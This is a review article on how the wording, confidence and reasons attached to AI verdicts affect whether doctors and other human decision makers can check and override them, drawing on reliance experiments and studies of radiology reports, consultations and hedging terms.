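# How the form of an AI verdict affects whether human decision makers can question it

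## What it means to question a verdict, and how it is measured

Hospitals, banks, courts and welfare offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to assess individual cases, and in many of these places a person still makes the decision. The system gives a verdict, such as a diagnosis, score, flag or recommendation, and a doctor, loan officer or caseworker acts on it or sets it aside. Institutions rely on that person to catch the system's mistakes. How well the person does so depends on their knowledge, the quality of the system and the form of the verdict, meaning how firm it is, which reasons come with it and whether the person can ask the system questions. Experiments on the form of verdicts became much more common from about 2020. Radiologists have faced a similar problem for much longer, because they send written conclusions to colleagues who must act on them.

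### One scan result in four forms

Suppose an AI system analyses a CT scan of a patient's chest and reaches the conclusion that a small lump in the lung, a nodule, is cancer. The case is invented. The doctor who ordered the scan might receive the conclusion in any of these forms:

- A bare label: "Malignant nodule."
- A label with a percentage: "Malignant nodule, 82%."
- A reasoned paragraph: "The 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe has a spiky edge and measured 6 mm a year ago. Both features favour cancer over an old scar. Arrange a biopsy within two weeks."
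- The same paragraph with an offer to discuss: "Ask about the measurements, the earlier scan or other possible causes."

All four messages point to cancer, but they differ in firmness. The bare label is the firmest because it leaves out every qualification. The percentage softens the verdict, and so does the verb "favour", one of many phrases doctors use to convey how likely a finding is. How useful a percentage is depends on its calibration. A score of 82% is informative if about 82 of every 100 nodules with that score turn out to be cancer. The spiky edge and the growth are reasons for the verdict. The wording is descriptive where it reports what the scan shows and directive where it tells the doctor to arrange a biopsy. "Within two weeks" adds urgency, which a system can also convey without words, for instance by moving the scan up a queue. The closing offer gives the doctor a chance to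 ask the system questions.

Form and content overlap somewhat, since "82%" carries information that the bare label lacks, but it counts as form here because the conclusion stays the same. Separating the elements matters mostly for interpreting experiments. If doctors caught more errors with the reasoned paragraph than with the label, nobody could tell whether the reasons, the softer verb or the deadline was responsible.

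### What a recipient needs in order to question a verdict

To question a verdict is to test it against evidence or argument, with a real possibility of rejecting or changing it. A person can express doubt without doing this. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) sorted users' replies in real chatbot conversations into accepting, checking (asking for a source, grounds or confirmation) and challenging (disputing the answer or proposing another). Of 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% checked or challenged it. They stress that this figure does not measure successful verification. A user who types "Are you sure?" and accepts the answer "yes" counts as checking, while one who looks the matter up elsewhere without saying so and then continues the conversation may count as accepting.

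To question a verdict in the fuller sense, a person needs something to check. The bare label leaves the doctor with only the scan, while the reasoned paragraph includes a claim about growth that the doctor can compare with last year's report. Fok and Weld (2023) make this the central test of an explanation in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps a person decide well to the extent that it lets them verify the verdict. They use the example of a maze. If an AI system reports only that a way out exists, a person has to trust it or solve the maze alone. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds. This check can confirm the verdict but not refute it, because a path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. Similarly, a doctor who finds that the nodule has not grown has removed one reason for suspecting cancer but has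 not shown that the nodule is harmless.

Fok and Weld checked 29 published results against this idea. In five of them, people working with the AI clearly did better than either the people or the AI alone, and in all five the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed this after the results were published, so the pattern is better read as a well-supported hypothesis than as a test of the idea.

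The recipient also needs enough knowledge to check the verdict, though less than they would need to produce it. Fok and Weld borrow this condition from older research on group problem-solving, which holds that members who cannot solve a problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution. The recipient must also have time to check and the authority to disagree. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions a person must meet to oversee a system effectively: causal power over what happens, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Intentions matter because a doctor with plenty of time and full authority will still miss errors if they don't care to look for them.

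Finally, questioning a verdict must be able to change the outcome. Even a courteous offer to discuss the verdict fails this condition if it only ever leads to the verdict being repeated. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan argue for contestability, the legal and design idea that people should be able to challenge a machine's output. They argue that explanation-based approaches tend to place challenges outside the system, in an appeal or exception procedure, whereas they want professionals to be able to probe and correct the system while working with it.

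The form of a verdict can give people something to check and a way to reply. Better wording can help only to a limited extent, because a doctor's ability to question a verdict also depends on workload and training.

Questioning a verdict also differs depending on who does it. The decision maker receives the verdict and is responsible for acting on it, while the decision subject is the person it concerns, such as a patient or benefit claimant. Much writing on the right to contest algorithms is about the subject. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a person who learns only that their risk score was 0.73, and who can't verify the calculation, compare it with similar cases or test what a different input would have produced. A caseworker who sees only the same number is hardly better off. But the two positions differ when a human has the final say. *Counterfactual Explanations and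 the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets such cases aside for simplicity, because the subject would then also need to understand how the human used the recommendation. The decision maker questions the verdict earlier, before there is a decision to appeal against, and the form of the verdict affects this kind of questioning most directly.

### Following, overriding and the right answer

Adherence means giving the same answer as the AI, and overriding means giving a different one. Neither is good or bad in itself. Overreliance, or rubber-stamping, means following wrong verdicts, usually because nobody checked them. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring correct verdicts. The goal is selective reliance, in which people follow correct verdicts more often than wrong ones. Researchers often call this appropriate reliance, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible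 AI* (2025) makes explicit that it requires both using good advice and refusing bad advice.

Agreement alone is a weak measure of either part. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a system is right in seven cases out of ten and a person follows it in seven out of ten. The rate of agreement is 70% whichever seven verdicts the person follows, but every final decision is correct if those are the seven right ones, and only 40% are correct if all three overrides fall on right verdicts.

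Researchers still disagree about how to measure appropriate reliance on AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to do so and found three approaches. Ten studies looked only at whether people's final answers agreed with the AI when it was right and differed from it when it was wrong. By this measure, a doctor who had already diagnosed cancer and then receives a correct verdict of cancer counts as relying appropriately without having relied on the AI. Another ten studies therefore recorded a first answer before showing the advice, then counted how often people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice or kept a right answer despite wrong advice. The remaining two assessed whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) excludes cases like the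 doctor's by defining reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation given that their own differs from it.

Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real workplaces have no step for recording a first answer, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. Also, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, who may not behave as specialists would.

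Fok and Weld have a more basic objection to grading reliance by outcomes. Suppose two loan applications have identical details and the AI gives both the same forecast of repayment, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, following the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge reliance by whether the person deferred when the AI was more likely to be right. Their criticism is fair for single decisions. Over many cases the luck averages out, so the shares of right and wrong verdicts that people followed remain informative. But where outcomes are partly random, no form of verdict will let people separate right verdicts from wrong ones perfectly.

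### Why less trust or less agreement is not better questioning

A fall in trust does not necessarily mean that people have become more vigilant. Trust is an attitude to a system as a whole, whereas reliance is what a person does with particular verdicts, and time pressure or low self-confidence can make people follow a system they distrust. A fall in agreement with the system's verdicts is a more direct measure, but it is still ambiguous, because people may be rejecting correct verdicts rather than wrong ones.

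*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports an experiment with 210 people. Participants read exchanges in which an AI system had chosen puzzle pieces on a person's instructions, and said whether they would accept each choice. With the system's default message, they accepted 79% of right choices and 78% of wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. When the message also described the chosen piece precisely, they still accepted 79% of right choices but only 57% of wrong ones. The researchers then added expressions of doubt to the description. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the doubt appeared, participants accepted 60% of right choices and 50% of wrong ones. They agreed less than with the description alone, and were also worse at telling right from wrong. The doubt helped only when the researchers placed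 it on wrong choices using the known answers, which a working system would not have. Participants then accepted 74% of right choices and 36% of wrong ones.

More agreement can be just as uninformative. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. When the display also showed what the system had concluded from each source separately, people followed its advice more often whether it was right or wrong, so they had become no better at judging it. The increase appeared only where the two sources agreed. People treated that agreement as proof, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed. Where the sources disagreed, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions.

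Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, measures sensitivity and criterion separately. Sensitivity is how well a person tells a real signal from noise, and the criterion is how much evidence they require before answering yes. If H is the share of real signals a person reports, F is the share of noise cases they mistake for signals, and Z is the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then sensitivity is Z(H) − Z(F) and the criterion is −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures with 290 people who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. AI recommendations lowered the criterion, so people said yes on less evidence. A test of accuracy alone would have missed this change, because overall accuracy did not differ detectably from that of people without AI. Participants who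 could explore the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as those with no AI, but they took longest, at 48.5 seconds a decision compared with 28.9 for those given a plain recommendation.

### A worked example

How much selectivity does it take for questioning to pay? Let p be the share of the AI's verdicts that are right. Let a be the share of right verdicts that the decision maker follows, b the share of wrong verdicts they follow, and r the chance that they find the right answer after overriding a wrong verdict. If each case has one right answer, then

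final accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b) × r.

The first term covers correct verdicts that the person kept, and the second covers wrong verdicts that the person rejected and then corrected. The numbers below are invented, with p = 0.8 and r = 0.5.

| Decision maker | Right verdicts followed (a) | Wrong verdicts followed (b) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 100% | 100% | 80% |
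| Doubts a little, evenly | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| Doubts a lot, evenly | 70% | 70% | 59% |
| Doubts selectively | 95% | 30% | 83% |

In a hundred cases, the system is right in 80 and wrong in 20. A person who rejects 30% of verdicts, whether right or wrong, rejects 24 right ones and 6 wrong ones. If they correct 3 of those 6, they end up with 59 right decisions. A more selective person rejects 4 right verdicts and 14 wrong ones, corrects 7 of the 14, and ends up with 83 right decisions. Evenly spread doubt does harm because right verdicts are much more common than wrong ones, and because a person who rejects a wrong verdict must still find the right answer.

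Under the formula, questioning verdicts gives higher accuracy than following them all only if (1 − p) × (1 − b) × r is larger than p × (1 − a). With these numbers, the share of wrong verdicts overridden must be more than eight times the share of right verdicts overridden. People must be more selective when the system is more accurate, and for one that is right 95% of the time, the share must be more than 38 times as large. A higher r also raises accuracy. If the selective person always found the right answer after overriding a wrong verdict, accuracy would reach 90%.

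Schoeffer and colleagues prove that in decisions with two options, where overriding a wrong verdict always yields the right answer, a person who cannot tell right from wrong verdicts can never expect to beat an AI that does better than chance. They applied their method to a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues and found that participants overrode right recommendations in 10.0% of cases and wrong ones in 4.1%, so their accuracy was about six percentage points below that of the AI alone. In small samples, a person who cannot tell right from wrong verdicts can still beat the AI by luck. If the AI is right in seven of ten cases and the person follows it in seven chosen at random and overrides it in the other three, the person does better than the AI 18% of the time.

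Data from real decisions suggest that people agreeing with AI too little is often a larger problem than agreeing too much. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. People adopted right advice that contradicted their first answer only 34% of the time, and kept a right first answer against wrong advice 80% of the time. The study compared this with a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement between the AI and the first person. The second person rejected wrong AI answers in only 47% of disagreements but sided with right ones in 71%. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, this procedure raised overall accuracy by about 4.5 points.

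That comparison and the formula both treat all errors as equal. A missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy do different harm, and a hospital might accept lower accuracy to miss fewer cancers. The example also takes the AI alone as its baseline. A doctor who would be right 65% of the time unaided still improves by reaching 73% with the AI, even though always following the AI would have been more accurate.

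### Why compare AI with radiology

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images and send a written report to the referrer, the clinician who ordered the test. The main parts of the report are the findings, which describe what the image shows, and the impression, which gives the radiologist's conclusion. A family doctor usually can't reread an MRI scan, yet has to decide whether to operate, treat or wait, and answers to the patient for that choice. A caseworker with a risk score is in much the same position. Radiology reports also have the same elements of form as AI verdicts. Radiologists choose how firmly to state a conclusion, which observations to mention, whether to recommend a further test, and when to phone the referrer instead of just filing the report.

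The referrer can also question the report, because they have examined the patient. If it suggests pneumonia in someone with no cough or fever, they have a reason to call and ask about it. People who cannot redo an analysis can sometimes check its result against evidence the analyst did not have.

The comparison with radiology has limits. A radiologist is a colleague the referrer knows, who signs the report and is accountable for it. Over the years a referrer learns that one radiologist writes "possible" about almost everything and another only when worried. The radiologist can also reread the image in light of what the referrer says and correct the report. An AI system has no professional standing to lose, and responsibility for its errors may be spread among a developer, a hospital and the person who used it. Biswas and Lin observe that if the recipient asks a chatbot to confirm a claim,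 the request may go back to the system that produced it. Many medical AI verdicts also go to radiologists, who, unlike referrers, can reread the image themselves. The comparison is therefore most useful for AI verdicts whose recipients cannot repeat the analysis, and less useful for remedies that depend on two people knowing each other.

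## Observation of radiologists explaining and discussing cases with colleagues

Radiologists write down most of their verdicts, but they also explain scans aloud to colleagues who want a second opinion or are planning an operation. Researchers have observed what radiologists include in these explanations and how often a conversation about a scan changes a patient's treatment. None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to different forms of explanation, so they are better evidence of what experts do than of what helps a listener catch a mistake.

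### What radiologists put into an explanation

Kaufman and Kirsh (2022), in *Cognitive Differences in Human and AI Explanation*, watched over video as 13 radiology practitioners in the United States interpreted chest X-rays. Seven were fully trained (attending radiologists) and six were still training in the specialty (residents). Each saw about 12 X-rays of patients with suspected COVID-19 and explained them as if a colleague had asked for a second opinion. Before each image, the researchers told them whether the colleague was an attending radiologist, a resident or a medical student. The researchers showed half of the images again with a different colleague so that they could compare explanations of the same image.

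Kaufman and Kirsh transcribed the explanations and sorted the words and phrases into seven kinds of segment. An invented explanation contains all of them:

"There's a white patch here at the base of the right lung. It's probably consolidation, because you can still see the airways running through it. With the fever, I'd say pneumonia. If the patch was already there last spring, I'd think about a tumour. Repeat the X-ray in six weeks. And with a patch this low, always check the side view, because soft tissue over the chest can look the same."

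(Consolidation is lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other material instead of air.)

| Segment | Words in the example | What the listener can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Region | "a white patch here at the base of the right lung" | Look at the same place |
| Finding, with a reason | "consolidation, because you can still see the airways" | Look for the airways |
| Impression, with a reason | "With the fever, I'd say pneumonia" | Confirm that the patient has a fever |
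| Next step | "Repeat the X-ray in six weeks" | Agree, or choose another test |
| Hedge | "probably" | See which step the speaker doubts |
| Alternative | "If the patch was already there last spring" | Find last spring's X-ray |
| Remark on the process | "always check the side view" | Make the same check on later images |

Radiologists usually explained a case by describing the region, then the finding, then the impression. Hedges, alternatives and remarks on the process could come at any point. One participant described reasoning in a different order, starting with a hypothesis based on the patient's symptoms and then searching the image for evidence for and against it.

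The content of the explanations depended heavily on the imagined listener. These are the averages per explanation. The hedging score gives more weight to words that express more doubt.

| | To attending radiologists | To residents | To students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total words | 110 | 151 | 280 |
| Finding terms | 1.72 | 2.13 | 2.64 |
| Remarks explaining a finding | 0.23 | 0.78 | 1.85 |
| Impression terms | 3.21 | 3.53 | 4.31 |
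| Remarks explaining an impression | 1.59 | 2.00 | 2.64 |
| Next steps | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Hedging (weighted) | 7.95 | 10.40 | 12.72 |
| Remarks on the process | 0.31 | 0.53 | 2.67 |

Students received significantly more remarks of every kind than attending radiologists did. Many of the extra remarks were teaching, such as how to recognise a finding or how to read an X-ray. The results for attending radiologists are more relevant to AI verdicts for experts. Speakers almost never told an attending radiologist how to recognise a finding, but they still usually gave one or two remarks on how the findings led to the impression.

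The hedging figures are harder to interpret. Explanations to students contained the most hedging in total, but they were also much longer, and their score per 100 words was the lowest, at 4.5, compared with 6.9 for residents and 7.2 for attending radiologists. Part of this difference may arise because Kaufman and Kirsh counted each distinct term only once, so repeating "maybe" in a long explanation didn't raise the score. It is therefore unclear whether radiologists expressed more doubt to students or just talked more.

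### Common ground

Kaufman and Kirsh explain these differences with two ideas from research on language. The first, common ground, is what each person in a conversation assumes the other already knows. The participants rated students' knowledge of radiology terms at 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, residents' at 4.7 and attending radiologists' at 6.2, and they explained more when they assumed less knowledge. The second is the philosopher Paul Grice's proposal that people cooperate in conversation by following certain maxims. The maxim of quantity is to say as much as the listener needs and no more, and the maxim of relevance is to keep to what matters for the purpose at hand. Together they predict that experts will give each other short explanations.

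The maxims also affect how listeners interpret an omission. If a colleague names a finding without describing it, an experienced listener can reasonably infer that it looks typical. That inference is unsafe when an AI system omits the description because its designers never built one in. Kaufman and Kirsh give the example of CheXpert, a system that classifies chest X-rays. Its output for one patient was the label "pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs), a probability of 0.824 and a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the areas that most influenced the result. This output contains a region and an impression but no finding, so a doctor can look at the coloured area without learning what to look for there. Language models can now write text with all seven kinds of segment, so supplying the finding is technically much easier than it was in 2022, though even fluent text may be based on wrong assumptions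 about its reader.

For *CheXplain* (2020), Xie, Chen and colleagues surveyed 39 referrers and 38 radiologists about explanations of chest X-rays, then designed and tested a prototype AI display with small groups of doctors. They distinguish explanation, which describes how a result came from the image, from justification, which supports the result with outside evidence such as an older X-ray or another type of scan. They conclude that referrers often want justification, which makes sense because referrers cannot reread the image themselves. But outside evidence can also mislead them. Two of the six people who tried the finished prototype thought the AI had analysed the patient's earlier X-rays, when the display only showed them alongside the AI's result.

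### Doubt about the image and doubt about its meaning

Kaufman and Kirsh found that radiologists hedged at nearly every stage of their explanations. Their most useful point for the design of AI verdicts is that a radiologist may doubt whether a shadow is real, or be sure of the shadow but doubt what it means. The first doubt arises because a fold of skin or a fault in the image can produce a shadow. The two doubts call for different responses, and an overall figure such as "COVID with 90% probability" does not distinguish them.

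A little arithmetic makes the problem clearer. Suppose a shadow can indicate cancer only if it is real. Then

chance of cancer = chance that the shadow is real × chance of cancer if it is real.

Two hypothetical patients could each have a 57% chance of cancer for different reasons. The first patient's shadow has a 60% chance of being real and, if real, a 95% chance of being cancer. The second patient's shadow has a 95% chance of being real and, if real, a 60% chance of being cancer. The sensible next step for the first patient is to repeat the image, which is quick and may settle the question. Repeating it for the second would only show the same shadow, so the doctor needs an older scan, a biopsy or more of the patient's history. The referrer's knowledge helps mainly with the second patient. A doctor who receives "57%" for both cannot tell which result to question on medical grounds and which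 patient to send back for another X-ray.

A radiologist who helped to design the CheXplain prototype made a similar complaint, asking what was in the gap between 90% and 100%. But in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty made people worse at telling right choices from wrong ones, so an AI system shouldn't necessarily hedge every step. Showing where the doubt lies is useful only if the system can identify which step is weak.

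Speakers can also use doubt to steer a decision. *Oncologists' Communication About Uncertain Information in Second Opinion Consultations* (van Someren, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12 recorded conversations between cancer specialists and patients in the Netherlands. Some specialists explained why they were unsure, for instance because no test can detect a few cancer cells left behind after surgery. From this, a patient can learn that further testing won't help. Others seemed to stress the uncertainty of options they disliked and pass over the drawbacks of the one they preferred. One described a drug trial as "basically a lottery" and mentioned no possible advantage. Statements of uncertainty can therefore be accurate but one-sided, although the researchers inferred these motives from the recordings, and patients are not in the position of colleagues.

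Kaufman and Kirsh's study covers only the people giving explanations. The explanations went one way, by design, to match AI systems that could not hold a conversation, so no listener was present to misunderstand, object or decide anything. The sample was small, and all the images concerned a single disease that radiologists were seeing constantly at the time, which may be why explanations to residents and attending radiologists differed so little. None of the three imagined listeners was a referrer, and all of them worked or trained in radiology and could look at the X-ray with some understanding. In *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, a later paper on the same 13 people, Kaufman and Kirsh (2023) argue that layered reasons would let users cross-examine an AI system and judge better when to rely on it. They suggest revealing the layers gradually to avoid overloading people. This design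 is plausible, but the study did not test it.

### How often a conversation changes the plan

Studies of consultation come closer to measuring a decision, because they record what doctors intended before and after talking to a radiologist. At the University of Michigan in 2015, acute care surgeons met a specialist abdominal radiologist twice a week. The surgeons picked patients whose treatment was still undecided, and they already knew the final written reports. *In-Person Communication Between Radiologists and Acute Care Surgeons* (Dickerson, Alam and colleagues, 2016) recorded the senior surgeon's diagnosis and plan before and after each of 100 reviews. The diagnosis changed in 43 cases, and the plan changed in 43. Nineteen of the new plans involved a change in surgery.

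In *Can we talk?*, Yee describes one of the patients, a 62-year-old man with abdominal pain. The surgeons had planned to drain a pocket of leaked bowel contents through a tube. In the meeting they learned that the hole in his colon was much larger than they had realised, and they removed that part of the colon instead.

The reviewing radiologist seriously disagreed with the written report in only 11 cases, so correcting bad reports cannot explain most of the changes in plan. At least 32 plans changed without such disagreement. Dickerson and colleagues think the main cause was that the surgeon and radiologist built up a shared picture of the patient's condition. Matthew Davenport, a member of the team, develops the idea in *Personal touch matters with referring physicians*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. He argues that a written report is a single step and cannot reflect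 information that turns up later, whereas in a conversation each side can respond to what the other knows.

This may well be right, but the study had no comparison group. The surgeons also saw the images with an expert beside them, went back over older scans and had to state their plan aloud. Some might have changed their minds after rereading the report for ten minutes alone.

The effect of conversation is even harder to isolate in a study of breast case conferences in Calgary, Canada. Surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and other specialists met every two weeks to discuss patients whose diagnosis or treatment was difficult. The doctor presenting a case first said what they would have done without the meeting. Foster, Bouchard-Fortier and colleagues (2016) report in *Effect of Multidisciplinary Case Conferences on Physician Decision Making* that the plan changed for 31 of 76 patients (41%).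 Seven patients avoided immediate surgery, and five went from a non-invasive plan to a biopsy or operation.

Of the 31 changes, 14 followed new or clarified information from the images alone, nine from pathology alone, and eight from a review of both. A breast radiologist and a pathologist looked again at the material for every case, so every patient received a second reading as well as a discussion. Foster and colleagues also defined change generously, counting any plan that emerged when the doctor had no definite plan beforehand, as in 14 of the 31 cases. When the doctor did have a plan, it changed for 17 of 62 patients (27%).

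The Calgary meetings also changed how pathologists there worded their reports. They used to write that surgeons should remove certain benign growths. Because the group had often debated whether removal was necessary, it agreed on a "recommendation for surgical consultation" instead. The new wording left the decision with the surgeon and the patient. Foster and colleagues did not measure whether surgeons then operated less often.

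### What remains after a specialist has written the report

Kasalak, Vister and colleagues (2024), in *What is the added value of specialist radiology review*, came closer to isolating the effect of the meeting itself. At their hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, a specialist radiologist reads and reports every scan before the team meets. Six radiologists recorded what happened at 68 meetings, counting a change to a patient's plan only when their contribution went beyond the written report. They counted 113 changes in 1,138 cases, or 9.9% (the paper prints 8.4%). Preparing for and attending the meetings took the radiologists 11,000 minutes, or about 97 minutes for each changed plan.

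The gap between 10% in Groningen and around 40% in Michigan and Calgary probably has several causes. In Groningen, specialists had already read the scans, which removed one source of new information. Case selection also differed, as the Michigan surgeons brought patients they were undecided about, while the Groningen lists included any patient whose scan the treating doctor wanted shown. Other doctors asked the Groningen radiologists only 191 questions, roughly one for every six cases. The type of disease also mattered, since the median share of changed plans was 22.5% in meetings on head and neck cancer and zero in meetings on chest cancers.

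Kasalak and colleagues recommend that doctors bring only cases where the report is incomplete or unclear, and write down their questions in advance. Their figures are consistent with the view that discussion helps mainly when the doctor has a question the report didn't answer, although they did not compare cases with and without questions. For AI systems, this would favour giving users an easy way to ask about doubtful cases over requiring them to discuss every case.

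### Whether the new plan is better

A changed plan shows that a meeting had influence, which could be good or bad. Kasalak and colleagues say they do not know whether the changes they recorded were justified, and Foster and colleagues could not determine the effect on patients.

A comparison from Miami shows in more detail what a group can add, and why its answer still needs checking. *Imaging-Based Disease Assessment and Management Recommendations* (Jubane, Rennick and colleagues, 2024) compared written radiology reports with the conclusions of a tumour board, a regular meeting where specialists agree on treatment for cancer patients. The patients had sarcoma, a rare cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat. The radiologist and the board agreed on whether the disease was growing, stable or shrinking in 214 of 248 cases (86%), but they agreed much less about what to do. Only 97 of 283 reports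 contained a recommendation, and the board made the same kind of recommendation in about 36% of those cases. Kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78 for the state of the disease and 0.18 for the recommendations.

In 28 of the 34 disagreements about the disease, the radiologist had reported growth and the board had not. One patient's tumours were slightly larger after four rounds of chemotherapy, and the radiologist suggested that the cancer was progressing. The board noticed that the tumours had also become less dense and contained fluid. It concluded that tissue inside them was dying and perhaps bleeding, which would mean the drugs were working. The patient stayed on the same treatment, and a later scan supported the board's view. Everyone accepted that the tumours were larger but disagreed about what this meant, and a one-word verdict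 such as "progression" conceals that kind of doubt.

The board often had clinical facts that the radiologist lacked when writing the report. It also included specialists who knew sarcoma better than some of the radiologists did. Either advantage could explain the disagreements, even if dialogue had no special benefit. Jubane and colleagues had no independent record of who was right in each case, so their figures measure how often the radiologist and the board differed, not how often the board corrected an error. The doctors who had ordered the scans carried out 71 of the 97 recommendations, possibly before the board had met.

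Breast screening in Norway provides rarer evidence because researchers could compare the result of a discussion with later diagnoses. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently and score it from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a score of 2 or more, they discuss whether to recall the woman for tests, and a third radiologist joins if they cannot agree. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022), Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues followed the results for 487,118 women.

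The discussions ended in 19,780 recalls and 30,242 dismissals. Of the recalled women, 3,024 (15%) had cancer. In 697 of these cases, one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal, but the discussion still led to a recall. Among the dismissed women, doctors diagnosed 117 cancers before the next screening and 277 at it, or about 1.3% in total. The discussions therefore did well at separating women who were more likely to have cancer from those who were less likely to, and spared about 30,000 women further tests.

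The radiologists probably also dismissed some suspicions that were right. Women whom they had discussed and decided not to recall had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer between screenings, compared with women whose mammograms both radiologists had scored as normal. However, Martiniussen and colleagues analysed women rather than individual breasts, so we can't tell how many tumours appeared where a radiologist had seen something. The programme also had no group without discussion, in which every suspicion led to a recall or a third radiologist decided alone.

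Evidence on survival is mixed, and it measures the effect of conversation even less directly. *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* (2026) cites a study of 13,722 women in Scotland in which deaths from breast cancer were 18% lower where hospitals had introduced team care. *Higher number of multidisciplinary tumor board meetings per case* compares 454 patients with and without a tumour board and reports no significant difference in overall survival. Team care changes which specialists a patient sees and which treatments are available, so even a clear gain in survival would not show that discussing the verdict had caused it.

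### Whether people ask when they can

Digital images let doctors view scans without visiting the radiology department, and *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* argues that they lost chances to clarify reports as a result. Some hospitals responded by moving reading rooms, where radiologists work, into clinics. In *An evaluation of the impact of clinically embedded reading rooms* (2013), Allison Tillack and James Borgstede compared two such rooms with two in a hospital basement. According to Ridley's *Key to clinician interaction?*, personal visits made up 46 of 100 contacts with other doctors in the clinic rooms and 5 of 75 in the basement.

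The clinic rooms handled more than twice as many scans as the basement rooms, and the rate of conversation was about the same in both. Counting visits and phone calls together, there were 10.0 conversations per 100 scans in the clinic rooms and 10.2 in the basement. Doctors near the radiologists came in person where others phoned. Even this difference in visits may reflect the habits of different specialties, because the clinic rooms dealt with breast, bone and joint images and the basement rooms with abdominal and brain images. One radiologist in a clinic room liked the arrangement but had trouble finishing the day's work because of interruptions.

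Doctors have made modest use of written channels to consult radiologists. AuntMinnie's *eConsult systems may benefit radiology-provider communication* describes a service that let doctors send questions to pediatric radiologists through the electronic patient record. It received 257 questions between 2021 and 2025, an average of 6.8 a month, and 48% of them were about how to interpret an image. Of 26 doctors who answered a survey, 81% said the service had helped their decisions. The survey reflects only the impressions of doctors who had used the service.

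Delay is one reason not to ask. The doctors whom Xie and colleagues surveyed waited between 15 minutes and a day to reach a radiologist, and only 56% were satisfied with the wait. An AI system that answers immediately would remove the wait, but experiments would need to test whether its answers help people judge the verdict. Xie and colleagues also found that referring doctors expected to want an explanation from an AI mostly when its result conflicted with their own view or they were unsure who was right. If they behave that way in practice, they are unlikely to question a wrong verdict that matches their own wrong guess, however easy it is to ask.

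Rank can also discourage people from speaking up. *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* cites a survey of 206 health professionals in Brazil, in which 21% of doctors and 33% of other staff said they hesitated to voice their opinions in tumour board meetings. Even so, 92% of respondents believed the meetings improved results for patients.

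## Surveys and audits of the words radiologists use for certainty

Radiologists and referrers never discuss most scans, so the referrer usually has only the written report. In it, radiologists usually express doubt with phrases such as "likely", "may represent" or "cannot exclude". Researchers have asked doctors what these phrases mean, counted them in hundreds of thousands of reports and, less often, compared them with what patients turned out to have.

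### What writers and readers take a phrase to mean

Later studies often start from a survey by Khorasani and colleagues (2003), *Is terminology used effectively to convey diagnostic certainty in radiology reports?* Doctors ranked 15 common phrases from most to least certain, and radiologists and the doctors who refer patients to them agreed poorly on the order. According to *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty*, radiologists agreed best about "diagnostic of" and "unlikely". Gunn and colleagues (2016) found that radiologists and primary care doctors both ranked "diagnostic for" and "represents" as the strongest signs of cancer. These phrases lie towards the ends of the scale. Agreement varied more on "likely" and "consistent with", which radiologists use far more often.

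da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, ran a similar survey at a cancer centre in São Paulo, Brazil. They asked 56 radiologists and 50 other doctors to place ten terms on a scale from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). Half of the terms appear here, with the average and the full range of answers.

| Term | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
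| Compatible | 9.2 (1–10) | 9.2 (6–10) |
| Suspicious | 8.2 (6–10) | 7.4 (5–9) |
| Possible | 6.9 (2–9) | 7.8 (5–9) |
| Indeterminate | 4.5 (1–10) | 4.9 (1–9) |
| Unlikely | 2.7 (1–8) | 2.9 (1–9) |

The two groups' averages were less than one point apart for every term, yet kappa was only between 0.10 and 0.35. Averages can match while individuals disagree, as they would if half the radiologists and half the referrers took "possible" to mean 30% and the rest took it to mean 70%. Each group would average 50%, but a randomly chosen radiologist and referrer would be 40 points apart half the time.

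The extreme answers need some caution, because someone who gave "compatible" a 1 may have read the scale backwards. The scale also recorded the order of the terms, not their probabilities, so an average of 7.8 for "possible" does not mean that doctors understood the word as a 78% chance.

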